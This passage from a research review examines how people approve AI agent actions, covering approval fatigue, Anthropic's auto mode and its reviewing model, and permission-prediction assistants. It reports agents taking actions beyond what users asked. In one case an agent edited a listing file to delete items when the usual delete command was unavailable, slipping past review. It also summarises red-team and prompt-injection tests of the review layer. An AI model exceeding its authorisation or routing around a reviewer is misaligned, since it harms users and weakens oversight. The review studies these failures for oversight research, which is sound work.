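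Researchers therefore have to decide which of an agent's actions to treat as the same before they can say whether a person's first approval predicts the next one. "Sends an email" is a broad group, and people's answers within it may be as inconsistent as in the first Android study (51%). "Replies to someone the user has written to before" is narrower and would probably give higher agreement, but covering a day's work would take many more groups like it. Reporting agreement for both groupings would show how much each extra distinction improves consistency, and whether the improvement justifies asking the user another question.

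## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that run agents already have records of what people allow, refuse and interrupt while doing real work with their own files and accounts. Most published figures on approvals come from Anthropic and are about Claude Code.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full automatic approval, in which Claude works without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

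Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise the agent differently, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That makes sense, since someone who sees no prompts can object only by interrupting. But Anthropic reports the trends in approvals and interruptions separately, so the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupt. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to catch a mistake.

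People interrupt for many reasons besides objecting to an action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32%). In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. The common reasons did not include Claude exceeding the user's permission, although some of the corrections may have been for that.

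Automatic approval could have risen because users learned to trust the agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which may have given them good reason to intervene less. But some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken time to find the setting. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit them.

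Another possibility is that careful users stopped using the agent. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always use automatic approval while 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 get tired of the prompts and leave, the share using automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although nobody has changed their approval setting.

Anthropic's comparison may have this problem. It included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before publication, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

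### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August, when it announced that automatic review would become the default on several plans. The refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Neither article gives the period or the number of prompts behind its figure, so the fall could come from less careful users, different users or a larger share of harmless requests.

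Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If people wanted 97% of the actions, someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97%.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous requests are rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But these were not Claude Code prompts, and people may not want an action even if they can undo it. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 125 actions a day would average one irreversible action a day.

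Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they can be critical when they have something worth reading. But a plan contains many decisions, and if people independently objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97^16). Once people have agreed to a plan, they also have good reason to approve the commands that carry it out.

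People's settings affect which prompts appear in the log. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A rule that automatically allows harmless commands removes easy approvals from the log, which should lower an attentive user's approval rate. People who approve everything may turn the checks off and disappear from the log. The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts and the people who still see them.

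### The case for automatic review

Anthropic used these figures to argue that manual approval often protects people less than it seems to, and that a second model could do better. In auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without review, and the second model checks most other actions. The second model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

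Auto mode also suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so even a rule that someone chose deliberately may have no effect while this mode is on.

To compare automatic and manual review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers had refused only 6, so adding their review to auto mode's would hardly have helped.

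The study also offers the most direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But if the dangerous commands weren't timed at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster. Testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

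Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this study, so we can't calculate d′ for either. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, though, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode.

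These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful. If the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm.

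Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because it sells an agent that is more useful when people can leave it running. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These users had chosen the mode, so they may have been more productive already. Anthropic also decides which comparisons to publish, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. It has also published some unflattering results, including one of its own tests in which auto mode failed to stop 17% of the dangerous actions.

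### How much the test matters

That 17% came from 52 real actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a code change as consent to overwrite the shared history.

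Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests that were deliberately hard to interpret. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job that sits next to other people's similarly named jobs. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 went beyond what the request covered. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 actions (81%).

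Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't review edits within a project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the items instead. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the reviewing model did check, it allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it checked (32%).

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Share allowed |
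|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real actions that people had refused or flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, March: invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. They also tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic made the default. But people most need a permission system for requests like these, where the user's wording leaves room for the agent to go too far. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether manual approval would have done better.

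Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented harmful actions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model in response, and the model's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer.

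The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study.

### What people hand to a browser agent

In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied which tasks people delegate to the agent built into Perplexity's Comet web browser. They analysed its use between July and October 2025 and classified every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 users. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%.

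The most common tasks were help with course exercises (9.4%), summarising or analysing research (6.7%), creating or editing documents (6.6%) and searching for products (6.4%). Buying a product and sending an email were on the researchers' list of 90 tasks, but neither reached the top ten.

People may have been reluctant to let the agent spend money, but shoppers also look at many products for each one they buy, with or without an agent. A better sign of reluctance would be how often people let the agent find a product and then bought it themselves. Travel had the highest average in Wheeler and colleagues' survey of what people would delegate, yet it made up less than 10% of Comet requests. People may be happy to delegate travel bookings but seldom need to make them.

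The log also includes some tasks that users didn't choose to delegate. A model decides from the user's request whether to start the agent, and in Perplexity's own tests about one in ten of its decisions to take control of the browser was wrong. The researchers also excluded all requests in private browsing mode and people who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training, so the study has the least data on the people most likely to restrict an agent.

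Yang and colleagues report that people moved towards productivity, learning and career tasks over time. In one analysis, they compare each user's first request with all requests. Heavy users count once in the first group and many times in the second, so the mix of tasks could differ even if no individual's habits changed. The start of the university term and Perplexity's promotions to students may also have contributed to the shift.

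Five of the paper's six authors worked at Perplexity, which benefits from evidence that people find its agent useful. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is mainly early adopters. They also had no approval rates to report. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' technical and safety features, Comet proceeds on its own once a user starts it.

How people use agents also depends on circumstances that have little to do with trust. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of usage data from OpenAI's Codex, treats OpenAI's employees as a separate group, partly because they have no usage limits and share advice on how to use the agent.

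### Records that would separate the explanations

A high approval rate can result from harmless requests, fatigue, trust, default settings or dissatisfied users leaving. A company could tell these causes apart by adding other records to its logs.

| Explanation | What the extra records would show |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | People rarely reverse approved actions and later say they wanted them |
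| Fatigue | As prompts accumulate, people answer faster and approve more actions that they later say they didn't want |
| Learned trust | The same person approves more of the kinds of action that have gone well, but still refuses unfamiliar ones |
| Default settings | Behaviour changes when the default does, although the tasks and people's later judgements stay the same |
| Departure of dissatisfied users | The average rises while each person's own rate stays flat, and those who left had refused or reversed more |

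Companies can fairly easily record when users reverse an agent's action, such as when a developer restores a deleted file or a shopper cancels an order. But the developer may not have minded the deletion, and restored the file only because the program stopped working. These records also leave out actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, and actions that users haven't noticed.

Edits are also ambiguous. If Ruth rewrites her agent's reply to a dinner invitation, she may dislike the wording but still want the agent to write the first draft. If she keeps deleting offers to bring dessert, the agent is probably making promises she didn't ask for. Asking her about a random sample of actions, including some she refused and some she left alone, would help to interpret both kinds of record.

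To tell whether users learned to trust an agent or dissatisfied users left, researchers need to follow the same people over time. A large sample isn't enough, because it can contain very few sessions per person. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. Researchers would also need to ask people who stopped using the agent why they left.

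Anthropic could also compare the same people's reversals and later judgements before and after auto mode became the default. Now that it is the default, the number of sessions that use it is weaker evidence of what people want. In the February study, people had to change a setting to get automatic approval, so even the 20% figure for new users was better evidence of a preference.

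## Predicted and simulated user choices

Usage logs record people's past decisions. If a model could use these records to predict a person's next decision, an agent could ask fewer questions, and researchers could test a permission interface on simulated users before recruiting real ones. In both cases, the model's guess replaces a person's answer, and its measured accuracy depends on which of that person's answers researchers compare it with.

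### A permission assistant

The researchers behind *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* used their survey about an imagined assistant to build a "permission assistant", a model that predicts whether a person would share a piece of data. It works in four steps:

1. **Find similar people.** The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each type of data in a particular context. Filled cells recorded whether the person would share the data. A model learned from these which people answer alike, then estimated the empty cells. This technique, collaborative filtering, also helps websites recommend films.
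2. **Keep the confident estimates.** The researchers kept only estimates in a range where error rates were below 5% for both sharing and refusing. These covered 35% of requests. Including the rest made the final predictions worse.
3. **Describe the person.** A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the person's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and views on privacy. It also received their earlier decisions, each with the request, the tool and the data involved, and the confident estimates from step 2 as further examples.
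4. **Predict the new decision.** The language model answered "allow" or "deny" and said how confident it was.

If people who answer like Ruth won't give a tax program their Social Security number, step 1 predicts that she won't either. Step 1 can't predict her choice for a type of data that nobody in the table has been asked about, but the language model can, because its input includes a description of the request.

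To test the assistant, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the questions and predicted the answers from the rest. They counted only "always share" and "never share" as correct answers, and excluded people who gave those answers in fewer than five scenarios. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people.

| Earlier requests it could learn from | Accuracy | Share of "never" answers it wrongly approved |
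|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Since 69% of the answers were "always", approving everything would have been more accurate than the assistant with no history. But it would also have approved every case where the user answered "never", while that assistant approved fewer than a third of them. With the full history, the assistant did much better than approving everything on both measures.

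When the researchers accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to decide the rest. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. The language model may therefore have added little for the decisions that a cautious product would automate.

The confident predictions were probably also the easy ones. The assistant was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone was willing to share. People disagreed about sharing payment details, and the assistant's predictions for these were 59% accurate. It refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people would have allowed.

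Some people were also much easier to predict than others. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was 49% for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. A company that reported only the average would hide that its assistant was wrong about half the time for that customer.

### What the 85% measures

The assistant predicted stated preferences. Participants gave all their answers in one session of about 18 minutes, so the assistant predicted each answer from others the same person gave minutes earlier or later. The 85.1% therefore doesn't measure how often the assistant would agree with a person's decision at a real prompt, or with their view of that decision a month later.

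The difference between predicting a user's stated preference and predicting their decision could be large. When participants in Yan's experiment were prompted about overreach actions that matched an earlier "never", they approved 43% of them. Even a model that predicted every "never" perfectly would often have been wrong about the decision.

The test also excluded every "ask me next time" answer, and these made up more than half of the answers in the survey. People who answer "always" or "never" have made up their minds, so their answers may be easier to predict. A working assistant would also have to recognise the undecided cases to know when to ask.

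The assistant's performance would also depend on how many requests people want to refuse. Suppose it kept the same error rates but people wanted 970 of every 1,000 actions. It would wrongly approve about 5 of the 30 unwanted actions and wrongly refuse about 144 of the wanted ones, so about 85% of its refusals would be mistakes. Its accuracy would still be 85%, compared with 97% for approving everything. If each refusal led to a prompt, the mistakes would take up some of the person's time, but if each refusal blocked the action, people would soon turn the assistant off.

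### Imitating a person from a profile

A new user has no earlier decisions to learn from. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether language models can instead imitate individuals from a profile. The study used real answers from five published studies of privacy and AI, including the survey behind the permission assistant.

They took 200 people from each study and divided each person's answers into two parts. The first became a profile, which could include demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. The second, which was kept out of the profile, held the person's answers to seven to ten questions about sharing data. Nine models had to answer those questions as that person would. The test covered 9,400 answers in all.

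On the agent-permission questions, models predicted which of four options each person chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was right 42.7% of the time when given the person's experience and attitudes. Picking at random would score 25%, and always giving the most common answer to each question scored 54.0%. Across all five studies, Gemini scored 40.4% and the most common answer scored 48.8%.

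Flemings and Annavaram warn that these scores aren't directly comparable, because the most-common-answer method used everyone's answers, including the ones it was predicting, while the language model was given none. Even so, a researcher who has already surveyed other people about a permission would probably predict a new person's answer better from the most common response than from that person's profile. But this method predicts the same answer for everyone, so it can't identify who would object.

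Profiles of people's experience and attitudes raised the models' average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, to 38.6%. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the privacy paradox, the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. But the models were predicting survey answers, many about hypothetical situations, so the test can't show such a gap. A simpler explanation is that general attitudes poorly predict answers to specific questions, as the compatibility principle would suggest.

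Models had the most trouble simulating the choices of people with a lot of AI experience. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models overestimate how freely these people share their data. This is a problem for research on agents, because early users of agents are likely to be experienced with AI.

PrivacySim's 42.7% accuracy and the permission assistant's 85.1% come from largely the same people, but the tasks were very different. PrivacySim kept all four answers, so a model that predicted "yes, always share" was wrong if the person had said "yes, but ask me next time". The assistant had only two possible answers and could usually learn from the person's earlier decisions. Without those decisions, it too was less accurate than always predicting the most common answer.

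### From one decision to a rule

Predictions can also become standing rules. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues built Janus, a platform for comparing ways of involving users in decisions about an agent's permissions. They used it to evaluate six permission assistants automatically in three scenarios. Yan reports that one of the six turns a single decision into a broader rule, and that tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

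Suppose Ruth approves a 35-dollar ride to the airport. An agent could infer that she allows this ride company, all transport or any payment below 50 dollars. Each rule fits what she did, but the last would also let the agent buy a lounge pass. The agent can't tell from her approval which rule she had in mind, if any.

Simulated users can show that such a failure is possible, because one later case that breaks the rule is enough. How often it happens depends on which requests real people get and where they draw their boundaries. PrivacySim's results are a reason to be careful about estimating that frequency from a simulation.

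### A coding agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with a developer. Before building the agent, the researchers surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig learns from developers in two ways. It saves their corrections and instructions as short notes and gives the relevant ones to the language model in later tasks. It also uses each approval or denial to update a statistical model that scores proposed actions on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its effect on security and how often the developer has refused similar changes. The agent goes ahead with high-scoring actions, goes ahead with mid-scoring ones but lists them in a summary for later review, and checks with the developer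 before taking low-scoring ones. If a developer approves five changes to a minor file, for example, the agent becomes less likely to ask about that file again.

Developers can also set firm limits that the software enforces regardless of the scores, such as never changing a particular folder. They can withdraw trust from one kind of change without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They trained the scoring model on 20 made-up past decisions for each developer. Hedwig then completed two programming tasks with 11 file changes. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read each developer's rules and judged which changes needed a check-in. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with the developer's preferences written in an instruction file.

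| Invented developer | Check-ins the judge required | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 required | 2, both required |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig protected the cautious developer better but interrupted the permissive one needlessly. The comparison leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which appear regardless of the instruction file, so a real cautious developer would have had more chances to object than the table shows. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the evaluation illustrative.

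No real developer took part in that evaluation. The researchers wrote the rules, generated decisions that followed them, trained Hedwig on those decisions and gave the judge a description of the same simulated developer. This tests whether Hedwig can learn a consistent pattern, but not whether real developers' decisions follow one or whether they would want an agent to act on it.

### When fatigue looks like a preference

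Using real approvals would make the test more realistic. But Salerno and colleagues found that fatigue affects how closely people monitor an agent, and a model can't infer from the approval alone whether the person wanted the action.

In the earlier example, Ruth approved 95 of 100 requests, although she wanted only 90 of the actions. A model that learned to approve everything would match 95% of her decisions but only 90% of her wishes. It would also let through all ten unwanted actions, including the three that she had stopped. People are easier to predict when they read requests less carefully. If Ruth grew more tired and approved 99 requests, the model would match 99% of her decisions, although her wishes were the same. For Tom, who approves everything without reading, it would match 100%.

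Hedwig's evaluation treated an approval rate of at least 90% as a preference for fewer check-ins. Ruth and Tom would both meet that threshold, and so would the average Claude Code user, according to Anthropic's figures. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help it distinguish Tom from someone who reads every prompt, but the 90% rule uses only the approval rate.

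Once a model starts approving actions itself, its mistakes also become harder to find. The person no longer sees prompts for those actions and can't refuse them, so the log contains no refusals that would show where the model was wrong. If the company counts the lack of complaints as success, the model will seem to have been right. Hedwig's summaries give developers a chance to notice a mistake, but someone too tired to read prompts may not read summaries either.

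An agent could limit this problem by asking about a random sample of the actions it would otherwise approve, perhaps one in 20. It could also record how many prompts the person had answered that day and how quickly they responded, and give less weight to a fast approval at the end of a long series. But speed is an imperfect sign, because people also answer quickly when they know what they want.

### A harder test for a predictor

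A convincing test would predict decisions on new tasks at a later date, then check the predictions against what people think of the actions afterwards. It could run like this:

1. The model learns from a person's answers and decisions over several weeks. The researchers then stop updating it.
2. A month later, the person gives the agent tasks of a kind that the model hasn't seen them do. The model records a prediction for each proposed action before any prompt appears, and the person never sees it.
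3. The person answers the prompts as usual.
4. Some days later, the person reviews a random sample of the actions, including ones they refused, and says which they wanted. The review doesn't show what they decided at the time.

The researchers can then score the same predictions against both the runtime decisions and the later judgements. A model that predicts the runtime decisions well but lets through most of the actions people didn't want has learned how people respond to prompts, including the effects of fatigue. Ideally, the model would match people's later judgements more closely than their own runtime decisions do. For Ruth, that would mean stopping more than three of the ten unwanted actions without refusing many of the 90 she wanted.

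The model should also have to beat simpler methods, such as approving everything, using other people's most common answer or applying the person's own standing rules. Researchers need to repeat these comparisons on just the actions the model predicts confidently, because those may be easy cases that nearly any method would get right.

The test needs a prompt for every action, while the finished product would show far fewer. The extra prompts could tire people and make their runtime decisions worse than in normal use, which would make the model look better by comparison. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing prompts for only a random half of the actions that the model is confident about, then collecting later judgements on both halves. Some unwanted actions would then go ahead, so the half without prompts should include only actions that people can undo.

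## Designing a study that separates the causes of a mismatch

Ruth said that an agent should never buy optional extras, then approved a lounge pass. Participants in Yan's experiment made the same kind of reversal in 24 of 56 cases, and the study can't show why. The reason matters for improving the interface, because a clearer prompt would help someone who hadn't read the old one but not someone who changed their mind because their flight was late.

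Any of six causes would produce a "never" in the survey and an "Allow" in the log, so studying those records more closely won't reveal which one is responsible. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to change something and see whether the mismatch goes away.

### Six causes and how to test them

| Cause | Ruth's case | What to expect if this is the cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | She tapped "Allow" without reading | Fewer mismatches when people have to read the details | On some prompts, make people pick the price from a list before the buttons work |
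| Misunderstanding of the setting | She thought "ask" would still block extras, so she took the prompt to be for something necessary | People change the setting once they know what it does | Quiz people on the setting, explain it, and let them revise it |
| A rule too broad for the case | One rule covered both the taxi and the lounge | Fewer mismatches with narrower rules | Give people broad or narrow rules at random |
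| New information | Her flight was late | More approvals when people know about the delay | Tell a random half about the delay |
| A changed preference | She has come to like extras | A new answer to the old question, even with no delay | Repeat the question word for word a week later |
| Error in the original question | "Optional extra" made her think of a hotel upgrade | Fewer mismatches when the question describes the lounge pass | Vary the wording at random |

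New information and a changed preference are easy to confuse because either would lead Ruth to approve something she had ruled out. To separate them, the researcher can ask Monday's question again in two versions, one unchanged and one that mentions a two-hour delay. If Ruth approved only because of the delay, she will still answer "never" to the unchanged version.

A mismatch caused by a poor survey question can also look like one caused by new information, since in both cases Ruth learns something from the prompt that the survey left out. With a poor question, the researcher could have included it in the survey. On Monday the researcher could have included the price of a lounge pass, but nobody knew yet that Thursday's flight would be late.

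People also answer inconsistently, so a different answer a week later doesn't prove that a preference has changed. The survey should therefore include some actions that never come up while the agent is running. If answers about those actions change as much as answers about the ones that do come up, using the agent probably didn't cause the change.

A good test of inattention has to involve the content of the action, such as its price or recipient. Asking people whether they were paying attention is a poor test, and so is counting their clicks. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how vigilant people feel, how active they are, and whether their checking could reveal a problem. One person they interviewed said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if it consisted of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

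Several causes can contribute to the same tap. Ruth might have skimmed the prompt and also had too broad a rule. The study can estimate how much removing each cause reduces mismatches, but it can't attribute every decision to a single cause, and the reductions need not add up to the total.

### An invented protocol

Suppose a researcher recruits 400 adults to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, much like Yan's. The software randomly assigns each person to one version of each of these:

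- Half answer preference questions before they start, and half do not.
- Half set four broad rules, such as one for all spending. The others set eight narrower rules, such as one for purchases they requested and another for purchases they did not.
- Half see a day with 2 overreach actions, and half see a day with 9.

Together these make eight groups of about 50. The researcher can control which actions the task calls for but not which ones people want, so she varies how often the agent overreaches and finds out later which actions were unwanted. Two overreach actions, the lounge pass and the deletion of an old timesheet, appear at the same points in everyone's day. If people let these two through more often when overreach is otherwise rare, the mix of actions has probably affected how carefully they supervise.

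The session then runs as follows:

1. People in the survey half say whether the assistant should do each of 12 things automatically, ask first, or never do them. For each person, a random half of the questions use general wording, and the rest use the words of the later prompt. Four of the 12 things will not come up during the day.
2. Everyone sets their rules, with nothing preselected, and takes a short quiz on what the assistant will do under them. The researcher records the first answers, corrects mistakes and lets everyone revise their rules. People begin supervising only when they have every answer right.
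3. Everyone supervises the 18 actions. Before the lounge pass comes up, a random half learn that the flight is two hours late. On a random half of the prompts, the buttons work only after the person has picked the right amount, recipient or file from a list.
4. Everyone reviews all 18 actions, including those that they or their rules stopped, and marks each as wanted, unwanted or "not sure". The review doesn't show what they decided at the time.
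5. A week later, everyone reviews the actions again and answers the preference questions, including the version with the delay. For the half who skipped the survey, this is the first time.

It is better to record people's first answers to a comprehension check than to exclude those who fail it, as many studies do. Excluding them would discard the misunderstandings this study is meant to measure. Keeping them lets researchers see whether people who answered wrong revise their rules more often than people who answered right.

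Because the software reveals the flight delay after people have set their rules, this protocol also avoids the selective exposure in Yan's rules group, where only people who had chosen "ask" saw a prompt. Among those who chose "ask" for the lounge pass, the people who hear about the delay should be much like those who don't, so the researcher can fairly compare their approvals.

The half who skip the survey show whether answering it changes what people do later. They answer it for the first time a week later, when they have used the assistant but have no earlier answers to stay consistent with. To help tell whether preferences changed, the researcher can compare these answers with those the other half gave before using the assistant.

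Suppose people's stated preferences conflict with their later decisions in 30% of cases after a general question and 18% after a question in the prompt's words. Using the prompt's wording would then remove 12 of the 30 percentage points. The researcher should calculate both figures from all the answers, not just the "never" answers, because the wording also affects who says "never".

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Researchers could draw the same distinction in the review by asking, for each refusal, whether the person objected to that particular action or to anything like it. Someone who refuses a lounge pass because it costs 25 dollars might welcome one for 10.

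Eight rules take longer to set than four, so the researcher should report how many people in each group started, finished, and came back after a week.

### Why 1,800 decisions carry less information than they seem to

If 100 people each make 18 decisions, the resulting 1,800 decisions are not independent pieces of evidence. For example, if one participant approves everything, their answers after the first few add little evidence about how other people behave.

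The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are. Suppose people approve half of all requests and ρ is 0.2. If you know that someone approved one request, the chance that they approve another rises from 50% to 60%. That seems a small difference, but it adds up over many decisions. With m decisions per person:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

equivalent independent decisions = all decisions / design effect

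With 18 decisions per participant, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.2 = 4.4, so the 1,800 decisions provide as much information as about 409 independent ones. If the approval rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about ±4.8 percentage points, compared with ±2.3 for 1,800 independent decisions.

| People | Decisions each | Total decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 1,800 | 409 |
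| 100 | 36 | 3,600 | 450 |
| 200 | 9 | 1,800 | 692 |
| 200 | 18 | 3,600 | 818 |

Doubling the number of people doubles the information, but lengthening the day adds very little. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.2, 100 people can provide no more information than 500 independent decisions, however long the day is. The 0.2 is an assumption, and a small pilot study could give a better estimate.

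These figures apply when the researcher compares different people, such as those with broad and narrow rules. When the researcher compares prompts with and without the price list, each person sees both kinds, so Tom's habit of approving everything affects both equally and cancels out. If the list has the same effect on everyone, 1,800 decisions split evenly between the two kinds of prompt give about as much precision as 2,250 independent ones. It therefore makes sense to show each person both versions wherever seeing one won't change how they respond to the other. The price list might not meet that condition, since it could make people read the next prompt more carefully too.

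A mixed model allows for these differences between people by including random effects:

log-odds of approval = baseline + effect of the design + person's leaning + action's appeal

The last two terms are the random effects. The model assumes that people's leanings follow a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary, and does the same for the actions' appeal. Yan used both such a model and a second method, which estimated each action's appeal separately and widened the margins of error to account for each person making repeated decisions.

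Researchers can't learn much about hotel upgrades from 400 people's opinions of one lounge pass. In the protocol, only two overreach actions appear in everyone's day, so a finding about how approval of those two changes with the mix of actions might not hold for other overreach actions. Drawing each person's actions from a larger pool would give a more general answer, though a less precise one for any single action.

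### Decisions to make before collecting data

The researcher should preregister the study by publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. The plan should cover how to score ask rules, since Yan's data could give an agreement rate of either 67% or 94% depending on the scoring. The researcher can leave ask rules and "not sure" answers out of the agreement rate and report them separately. The researcher should compare the final review with the outcomes that rules settled and, separately, with people's answers to prompts. To show how much the rules settled, the study should count actions, not rules, because half the participants have twice as many rules as the other half.

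The plan should also name the main comparison. If the researcher tested each of the six causes separately and none had any effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one looked statistically significant.

To claim that two designs work equally well, a researcher has to choose a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't support the claim, because a small study can easily miss a large difference.

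Yan's results illustrate this. Among the participants recruited before the later additions, the rules group completed 0.7 percentage points more of the required actions than the review group, with an interval from 1.9 points fewer to 3.4 more. If Yan had set a margin of 5 points in advance, this result would have shown that standing rules were not unacceptably worse for completing the task. For agreement with earlier preferences, the interval in the full sample ran from 10.8 points worse to 4.2 better, which would have failed the same test and establishes neither a difference nor equality.

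Choosing a margin now would prove little, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick one that fits it.

A study needs more people when it sets a smaller margin for how much worse one design can be than another. Suppose two designs stop overreach equally well, people approve about half of the overreach actions they see, and each person sees nine, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions. For an 80% chance of showing that one design is no more than 10 points worse, a study needs about 115 people per design. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 455. The protocol has 200 people per rule design, but half of them see only two overreach actions, so it could test a margin of 10 points but not 5.

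Even 10 points may be too lenient, because it would allow nearly one extra action per person over nine overreach actions. That might be tolerable if the action is deleting an old timesheet, but less so if it is publicly announcing that the house is empty.

### Does an imaginary risk work?

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. The protocol has the same weakness because its participants don't lose real money or privacy.

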